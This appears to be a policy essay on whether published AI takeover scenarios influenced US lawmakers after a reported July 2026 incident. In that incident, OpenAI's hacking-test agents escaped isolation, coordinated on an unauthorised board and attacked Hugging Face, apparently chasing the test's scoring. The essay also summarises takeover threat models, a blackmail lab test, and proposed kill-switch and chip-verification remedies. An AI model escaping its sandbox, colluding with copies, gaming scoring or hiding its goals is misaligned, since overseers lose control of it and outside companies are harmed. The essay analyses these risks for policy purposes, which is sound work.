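Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

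The attack was sudden and unprecedented in scale, and officials learned of it at about the same time as the public, so it meets most of Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. The harm was modest, as the attack affected one company and injured nobody. President Trump's technology adviser received a briefing, and Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed the "AI Kill Switch Act", according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Lieu's office. Most of the response came eight weeks later.

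On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His warning had 142 million views on X within about a day and a half, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The head of Anthropic's alignment science team, who was staying in his job, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, who said developers carried on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believed less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first.

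The next day, politicians who seldom agree gave similar warnings. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described "a blind race to build a death machine first", and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually argues for beating China, called the risks dangerous and frightening. One member of the House wanted a special session of Congress on AI and another a new regulatory agency, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Two days later, Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency".

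Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and two other researchers (The Next Web, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). A week later lawmakers introduced a bill to ban superintelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

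The midterm elections followed on 3 November. On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and that Congress still allowed companies to build it "without even the most basic safeguards", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). He planned to reintroduce his bill in January. Anthropic had just announced a slowdown of its own. Common Dreams reported that the company was halting work on its most advanced models, but IBTimes UK reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* that it would delay training the next one.

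### Was this a policy window?

Mucciaroni criticized Kingdon's approach because analysts infer a policy window from the policy change that followed. Here, the evidence of a window came before any such change. In September, when no law was close to passing, reporters were already describing a sudden surge of proposals, and House Democrats were considering a select committee on AI if they won the chamber. Cardwell's speech of February 1871 is similar evidence.

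A comparison with the spring suggests that timing made a large difference. On 29 April Sanders hosted a public discussion in the Capitol with American and Chinese researchers. All four panellists thought that Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction was not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), and one complained that three years of warnings had produced little government response. Axios notes that Anthropic's chief executive had been saying similar things for years. Coxon's message in September was not new, but it came after the Hugging Face attack and two months before an election. The messenger was also different, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

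Herweg divides the policy window into an agenda window and a decision window, which helps explain why so little had become law by December. The agenda window was clearly open, but it was doubtful that the decision window was, because members disagreed about what to limit, Congress had few working days left, and Trump had warned that burdensome rules could make America lose the race. The Hindustan Times reported little sign that a gridlocked Congress would pass anything. The accord of 29 September needed no vote and was not binding.

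The scenarios were published before these events. *AI 2027* came out fifteen months before the attack, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ten months before, and Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* more than seven years before. Similarly, *Contagion* was nine years old when Matt Hancock needed it. The AI scenarios therefore meet the timing condition for influencing the agenda, although their writers couldn't have arranged this. It is still unproven that they meet it for any decision.

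### Incidents, insiders or scenarios?

Good timing helps only if somebody uses the scenario. The five lawmakers in Axios's account (Murphy, Lieu, Sanders, Cruz and Don Beyer of Virginia) were reacting to what insiders said while Washington was still unsettled by the Hugging Face attack, and none of them names a published scenario. Hawley was investigating the attack. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, likewise linked the proposals from both parties to recent cyber incidents. In his December speech, Sanders cited leading researchers, rogue agents, and recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email. A thorough search of the Congressional Record might find a member quoting *AI 2027*, but if scenarios were an important source of the alarm, somebody would probably have mentioned one in September.

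The Lieu and Moran bill does contain the phrase "loss-of-control scenario". It means a case in which an AI model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. That definition covers an incident like the one in July and does not depend on a fictional story.

Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the Hindustan Times article, thought Coxon's warning worked because most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. This can't be literally true of Congress, since Sanders's panel had met in April and Anthropic's head of policy had testified the year before. Coxon differed from those witnesses mainly in that he gave up his job and, according to NDTV, left before his shares in the company vested. Critics of AI companies often dismiss talk of catastrophe as marketing, but that is harder to do when the speaker has given up money by leaving.

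Scenarios may have had an indirect influence through their authors. On 30 September, Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, testified before Hawley's subcommittee. By his account in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster and based his argument on the July attack. He said that the "Swarm", as the agents called themselves, had about a thousand members, and that companies that automated their research would have swarms hundreds of times larger. Humans now manage AI systems much as they would employees, but he argued that they would then be more like a board of directors, dependent on explanations written by the AI. He also quoted a current OpenAI researcher on how dependent the researcher's colleagues were becoming.

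That retells the middle of *AI 2027* with a real incident in place of the invented ones. Kokotajlo was what Knaggård calls a problem broker, and the scenario's fame may have helped him get the invitation, although his career at OpenAI would be reason enough. Two years of scenarios could also have made the idea of AI escaping control less strange to congressional staff, a process Kingdon calls "softening up". This is plausible but very hard to test. The 2023 statement by AI researchers and executives about the risk of extinction, which Sanders also cited, had been making the idea more familiar since before *AI 2027* existed.

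### Three accounts of how control is lost

Takeover stories differ, so an adviser must choose one before checking it. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research, and a model with its own goals designs a successor that is loyal to that model.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a story about a company, Galvanic, that sets its AI, Sable, to work overnight on famous mathematical problems. Sable reasons partly in a form its makers can't read, and works out how to preserve its aims through further training. After its release, copies of Sable obtain money and computing power outside Galvanic's control and eventually spread a virus that causes cancer. With so many people ill, the survivors hand more work to AI, and Sable improves itself until it no longer needs them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect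 these events to happen. They compare the problem to a chess game against a much stronger program, in which a spectator can predict the winner but not the moves.

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, wrote that things would probably not go wrong through a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. In the first half of the essay, companies and governments use AI to pursue whatever they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes instead of less crime. People gradually lose the ability to understand or correct the results, though no machine attacks anyone. In the second half, training also produces systems that seek influence and behave well as long as that brings them more of it. Eventually, when society can no longer manage without them, many of these systems stop cooperating at once, perhaps during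 a war or a serious cyber-attack.

### What an adviser can check

In April 2025 nearly all of this was speculation about future systems. By the end of 2026 an adviser could compare several of the early steps with real events.

AI systems now write most of the code at some leading companies. Kokotajlo told the senators that they write almost all of it, and *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives Anthropic's own figure for May 2026 as over 80 per cent. But writing code is only part of research, and the size of the speed-up is still disputed.

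The July attack is the best evidence on whether agents will break out and work together. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Nothing like this happens before 2027 in *AI 2027*, so on this point events moved faster than the scenario.

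However, OpenAI was testing these agents on hacking, so it is no surprise that they could hack. METR also thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, and as far as it could tell, this motive was short-term and had nothing to do with power. Breaking into a company for that reason is alarming, but the agents were more like the systems in the first half of Christiano's essay, which pursue the measure instead of the purpose behind it, than like Agent-4 or Sable.

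All three accounts need AI systems with lasting aims that their developers did not intend, although the first half of Christiano's can do without them. The evidence on such aims comes mostly from laboratories. In the blackmail test that Dunn asked about, researchers put the model into a fictional situation they had written, so the result shows what a model may do under pressure, but not that any model in use is secretly pursuing a goal. This step is also unusually hard to rule out, because a model that hid its aims well would look much like one that had none.

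Dependence on AI is easier to track. A regulator could ask a bank or a power company every year how long it could operate with its AI systems switched off. Services fail for many reasons, so an adviser would have to establish the cause of each disruption that Sanders listed in December before counting it as evidence for Christiano's picture of many automated systems failing together.

| Step | Where it appears | Evidence by December 2026 |
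|---|---|---|
| AI does much of the work of building AI | *AI 2027* | True of code; the effect on the pace of research is disputed |
| Agents escape their limits and attack outside systems | *AI 2027*, Yudkowsky and Soares | It has happened, during a hacking test |
| Copies coordinate without permission | *AI 2027*, Yudkowsky and Soares | It has happened, for a short-term purpose |
| AI hides lasting goals of its own | All three | Suggestive laboratory tests; no confirmed case in use |
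| Society can't function without the AI it would need to switch off | All three | Measurable, but not yet measured systematically |
| AI gains a decisive strategic advantage | *AI 2027*, Yudkowsky and Soares | Conjecture |

### The step that nobody can test

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. No person, company or country has ever had one, so there is no precedent for judging how quickly an AI could get it or what would stop it. In *AI 2027* the advantage comes from robot factories that multiply very quickly once humans have handed over control. Sable gets its advantage from biology and from people's growing need for its help.

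Sceptics can accept everything that happened in July and still doubt this step. Agents that break into one company have not shown that they could run a power station or defeat an army, and the governments and companies they threatened would fight back with AI of their own. At the April roundtable Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, told lawmakers "I don't think it's going to kill us", though he also wanted the government to pay for serious research on AI safety. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the limits of today's agents are weak evidence about a system far more capable than any human. But the chess comparison assumes that the AI is already much the stronger player and that the world is enough like chess for the stronger player to win. An adviser can't verify either assumption.

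Nobody can test the whole step, as with the national collapse in *One Second After*, but an official can ask for evidence on parts of it, such as how fast factories could expand or how much an AI would help someone make a pathogen. At the June 2025 hearing, Beall asked Congress for a classified programme to test models for this sort of danger, including the risk of losing control of them. Its staff would need to be independent of the AI companies, which have reasons to exaggerate or understate a danger.

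AI takeover scenarios partly meet the requirement for a concrete mechanism. Their early steps are specific enough to check, and some have come true. This should raise an official's estimate of the rest, though by less than a dramatic incident might suggest. In the earlier example of ten steps, each 80 per cent likely, once two steps have happened the chance of the whole story rises from 11 per cent to about 17 per cent (0.8⁸). If one of the remaining eight is gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and an official gives it 10 per cent instead of 80, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. People who fear a takeover and people who don't disagree mostly about the probability of that step, and nothing that happened in 2026 measured it.

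## Do AI takeover scenarios give officials something they can do?

Even an official who fully believed *AI 2027* would not know what to order. The AI Futures Project wrote that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation", and it contains nothing as easy to copy as Clarke's Spaceguard. In July 2026 the same group published a far-reaching remedy, a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Members of Congress have proposed much smaller measures.

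### Who could switch off Agent-4?

The two endings of *AI 2027* depend on whether a committee tells OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4, the model suspected of sabotage. No such committee exists, so a real official who wanted a company to stop using such a model would need some other authority.

The company's chief executive could give the order most easily, because chief executives don't need anyone's permission to stop using their own company's model. Anthropic's slowdown of December 2026 was a decision of this kind. But OpenBrain has a Chinese rival two months behind, and OpenBrain's chief executive would lose more than almost anyone by stopping.

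A president's powers are less clear. The Defense Production Act and earlier nationalisations probably don't give the government authority to take over AI companies, although a commenter on the launch post for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thought they did. The Act mainly lets a president direct scarce materials and make firms fill government orders first, so it is better suited to getting things made than to stopping them. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A company might obey a president anyway, but a lawsuit could easily use up the two months.

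The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would fill this gap by letting officials shut down dangerous models. But the committee's main reason to hesitate would remain, because American officials can't give orders to a company in China.

### The deal, step by step

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", tries to deal with both companies at once. It came out on 9 July 2026, two days before OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face. Its six authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction. They assume the American government makes the choices they recommend, then try to predict what everyone else would do.

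In the story, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that doesn't change much. AI then dominates the presidential election of 2028, and the candidates argue over five plans, which Daniel Kokotajlo described to Lawfare:

- Plan D is to race as fast as possible.
- Plan C is to slow down by a few months for safety while staying ahead of China.
- Plan B is to slow down and also hold China back, through strict export controls, sabotage or even military strikes.
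- Plan S is to shut down the development of more advanced AI.
- Plan A is to agree with China on a slowdown that each side can verify.

The winner chooses Plan A, and the two countries make the deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how it is supposed to work when neither side trusts the other:

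1. The two governments take joint control of new AI chips. Only a few companies design such chips and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors can watch all of them and see that chips go only to licensed buyers.
2. They trace the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the rest. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5 per cent.
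3. They move these chips into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's.
4. Companies publish how they train new models. Conversations with customers stay private, in separate data centres whose internal connections are too slow for efficient training.
5. Both countries set the same limit on how capable AI may become, and raise it together.
6. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the best human experts. They keep it under close guard and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe, which the story has them do by 2040.

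The authors give reasons for not waiting longer. Arms-control agreements tend to break down, and Alexander mentions the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years. Better chips and methods will eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide. One side may also be training a secret model on the 1.5 per cent of chips that nobody found, though the authors calculate that this side would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

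Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times the power makes it ten times as fast, so speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. A secret project with the 1.5 per cent of a country's chips that inspectors missed would then run at about an eighth of the speed of a project with all of them (√0.015 ≈ 0.12). If inspectors missed 5 per cent, it would run at more than a fifth. The 98.5 per cent is the plan's own estimate, and nobody has tested it by looking for the chips.

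The same rule explains why the plan would require every new data centre to have a kill switch that either government can use. The world would keep building data centres while the deal lasts. If the deal collapsed after computing power had grown a hundredfold, a final race that would have taken a year in 2029 might take about five weeks. For anyone who doubts that the switches would work, Kokotajlo suggests that America build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada. The other side could easily seize them there, though their owners would presumably destroy the chips first.

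### Writing the story in which the policy works

The AI Futures Project presented its plan as a story partly to find flaws in it. The project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains this method, called "scenario scrutiny". Someone who favours a policy tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each point what would happen next and whether everyone involved is still acting in their own interest. If they can't write such a story, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

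One example is AI liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause. Suppose Congress had passed a strict liability law in 2026 and the events of *AI 2027* then took place. The law might have prevented some risky products from reaching the public. But when OpenBrain's researchers began to suspect Agent-4, the company would still have had to choose between losing control of it and losing the lead to China. The AI Futures Project concedes that liability could be worth having for other reasons, as part of a larger package.

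The method also changed Plan A. In an early draft, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best programmers. The writers then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification equipment, much of which did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, and they say this changed their real priorities as well as the plot. An ordinary policy paper could have called for "a verified agreement" without anyone asking when the equipment would be ready.

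Kokotajlo would like governments to go further and test their AI plans in war games against someone trying to wreck them. His example is the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one Japanese war game before the battle, the officer playing the Americans put his fleet to the north and destroyed the attackers. The planners didn't want to give up their plan, so they dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans did not know about the attack. The Americans did know, and the battle went much as it had in the game.

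People who scrutinise their own scenarios face the same temptation, and they also write the enemy's moves. The AI Futures Project admits that writers may become more confident in a plan just because they have described it in detail, and may overestimate the chance of the one future they wrote about. It compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client should insist on seeing the blueprint, but it doesn't prove that the builder deserves the contract. One reader also objected that the test assumes governments follow their interests, while some leaders act on ego or whim.

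Few rival plans have been through anything similar. In *Plan A*, posted the day after the launch, Larsen (2026) says that no other proposal for managing superintelligence has a public scenario nearly as detailed. He co-wrote the plan, but anyone who disagrees could answer by publishing a better scenario.

### Did the authors assume the hard part?

Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He writes that both countries may well fear losing control of AI, but that this shared fear doesn't settle who keeps the lead, who sets the limits or who inspects buildings linked to the military. Semafor's *View* similarly said that the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale", in which leaders put aside politics and greed for humanity's sake.

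This objection is strong against the American half of the story. China's behaviour is meant to be believable because a country that is losing a race should welcome an enforced tie. But the same argument gives America, which is ahead, a reason to refuse, and the story avoids this problem by making the president wise. The reader who commented on the launch post thought most politicians would not even connect AI with China, and that a candidate who promised to take over the AI companies would beat one who offered a complicated treaty. The plan hardly addresses that possibility.

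Its authors don't claim that the politics are easy. In a podcast interview recorded two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that they put the chance of Plan A or something like it at between 5 and 20 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks that even with the plan in place, the chance of total catastrophe is roughly 15 per cent. According to his interviewer on Lawfare, the attack led him to lower the probability of Plan D, the unrestrained race, from 30 to 20 per cent, but to raise Plan A's only from 15 to 18. He evidently expects a frightened government to act, but probably not by adopting Plan A.

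Axios' *First look* listed the obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress and tension with China. Kokotajlo replied that it is still good to recommend the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". He told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into something compelling.

That is a reasonable position for a researcher. If he is right about the danger, a plan that officials in Washington would accept but that let the race continue would be worse advice than an unpopular plan that ended it. But his position leaves the work of a policy entrepreneur to others, and there may be nobody who does it. Paul Ellwood thought that compromise had ruined his plan for health maintenance organisations. Nobody has yet had to bargain over the researcher's plan, but someone will have to, and compromise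 could ruin it too.

In the story, almost nothing important happens until the deal with China. Kokotajlo now thinks he should have put serious domestic rules first, because they would be easier to pass and China would be more likely to join an arrangement that America had already adopted. He also argues that Chinese companies depend so much on copying American progress that slowing America would slow them too. Starting with domestic rules gives officials much more to do, because Congress can regulate American companies without China's agreement. It also partly answers a criticism from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who thinks the group's constant talk of a race with China reinforces the idea that there is a race to win. Kokotajlo said Ngo might be right.

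Other critics object to the surveillance. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander says the plan would require chip factories, large buyers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers to get permission to resell. He compares this to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which still costs only $14 for a month's supply. The comparison works for the domestic rules, which an ordinary regulator could enforce. It works less well for software that lets a foreign government switch off American data centres, since pharmacies don't have to give foreign governments that kind of control.

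### A ban, a kill switch and a form to fill in

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed a larger remedy than Plan A. Its draft international agreement, also led by the United States and China, would halt dangerous advances until people can develop AI without the risk of catastrophe. It would limit how much computing a company may use to train a model, restrict some kinds of research, and track chips to detect violations, but it would still allow today's safe uses. This is close to Kokotajlo's Plan S. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the story of Sable, belong to the institute, so the agreement is easy to link to a takeover scenario. But no government is known to have adopted the draft, so the link is only between two documents from the same organisation.

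Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead proposed a national law to ban superintelligence, which had not passed by early December. Sanders is not known to have cited a scenario in support of it. A ban is easy to explain, but a regulator would have to recognise a forbidden system before anyone had finished building it. That is why both Plan A and the institute's draft rely on measuring computing power and inspecting chips.

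The Kill Switch Act had not become law by then either, and it was a response to the July attack, not to a published story.

Incident reporting is the least demanding measure. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law grew out of recommendations from experts appointed by the governor, not out of fiction. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, but the July attack injured nobody, so a company could argue that a similar attack did not count under that heading. OpenAI also traced the attack to its own agents only after the attack was public, so a duty to report wouldn't have helped officials learn of it much sooner.

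The table compares three remedies by Kingdon's five tests for whether a proposal survives, by who can order them, and by how anyone would know that they had worked. The entries are rough judgements.

| Test | Plan A's deal with China | Power to shut down a dangerous model | Duty to report incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could somebody carry it out? | Perhaps, once monitoring equipment exists | Yes, unless copies have spread elsewhere | Yes |
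| Does it fit specialists' values? | Disputed, because of the inspections and shared kill switches | Partly, since a government could misuse it | Mostly |
| Is the cost tolerable, and who pays? | Cheap equipment, but companies give up speed and America gives up its lead | Low until somebody uses it, then high for one company | Low, and companies pay |
| Would the public go along? | Unclear | Probably | Probably |
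| Are officials receptive? | Few so far | Sponsors in both parties | Yes, in California |
| Who can order it, and how? | A president can open talks, but China must agree and Congress must pass the domestic rules | An official, once Congress has passed a law | A legislature, then a regulator |
| How would anyone know it had worked? | The share of known chips that inspectors have found, though hidden ones stay uncounted | Drills, and then a real emergency | The number and speed of reports, though not the incidents nobody reports |

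The measures that are easiest to order would prevent the least of what happens in *AI 2027*. With an incident report, the government might have learned of Agent-4's suspected sabotage before it leaked to the newspapers. A shutdown power would have let an official act on that report. Only the deal with China would have removed the reason not to use that power, which was the fear of falling behind China.

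The deal has one advantage over the ban promoted in *Slaughterbots*, because only two governments have to agree at the start instead of 128. But those two also have the most to give up. Semafor noted that China's top diplomat had recently said Beijing was speeding up work on a global organisation for AI cooperation. That is some sign of interest, but it is a long way from admitting American inspectors. In Washington, a formal treaty would also need approval from two-thirds of the Senate, although presidents often avoid this by making other kinds of agreement.

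### A plan in the drawer

The best argument for writing Plan A now is that nobody will have time to write it later. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes that change. Kokotajlo expects an American president to panic about AI at some point, and hopes that ideas such as Plan A will already be part of the public debate by then, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian report that draws on the Washington Post.

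This fits what Kingdon called softening up. The 2008 bank rescue and the 2022 law on reporting cyber-attacks both drew on earlier proposals, but Congress could pass those measures without another country's agreement. A closer precedent for a deal between rivals is Reagan's 1981 missile proposal, which became the core of the INF Treaty six years later, after the Soviet Union had a new leader. An ambitious international proposal can therefore survive until political conditions allow it, though Kokotajlo thinks we have less than six years. In August 2026 he told Lawfare that superintelligence would probably arrive by 2030.

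Officials also have to be able to carry out a crisis plan when the crisis comes. Alexander estimates that the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to develop. If the crisis came next month, a president who believed all of Plan A could propose the deal to China but could not verify that China was complying. The small measures matter here because some of them are early steps of the large one.

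*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, argues that governments should prepare to slow AI down, although the group isn't sure that doing so would do more good than harm. The paper responds to an open letter in which AI company employees asked governments to "pace" development, rather than to a scenario. Its 23 measures are meant to have few downsides, or clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous, and to avoid putting cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage. They include giving government a better view of automated research, training officials to understand it, and speeding up the development of verification technology. Fist, Khan and colleagues warn that without such preparation, their preferred way of slowing down will be impossible to carry out later.

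Kokotajlo's list of smaller steps is similar in places. It includes tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and making companies use, for example, 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research. The limit on research computing would slow AI research directly, and an American regulator with the right law could enforce it without China. Fist and colleagues can agree with Kokotajlo on verification but disagree about its purpose. They want to extend America's lead over China, partly to gain more time and a stronger position in negotiations, whereas Plan A would eliminate that lead.

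Small measures risk preventing stronger ones, because a policy window closes when officials seem to have fixed the problem. If Congress passed a reporting law in 2027, its members could tell voters that they had dealt with rogue AI, while the companies filed their reports and kept racing. Something like this may have happened after the 1983 hacking scare, when Congress made computer break-ins a crime but did nothing about weak passwords. The transparency law in *AI 2040* also changes very little, but in that story the alarm keeps growing and a stronger policy follows. *AI 2040* gives no strong reason to expect the same in reality.

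Refusing small measures until the large plan becomes possible would be a worse gamble, because its own authors put its chances at no more than one in five. A sensible official would ask what each small measure makes possible next. A register of AI chips would help enforce a domestic limit, an agreement with China or the institute's much stricter draft. A reporting duty helps with the next step only if the reports go to someone who can act on them, a power the Kill Switch Act would create.

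Verification technology passes this test most easily. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial equipment would cost a few billion dollars, and that verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. Alexander says he has recommended grants to organisations working on it. A government department could fund the same research from an ordinary budget without first deciding whether AI will try to take over.
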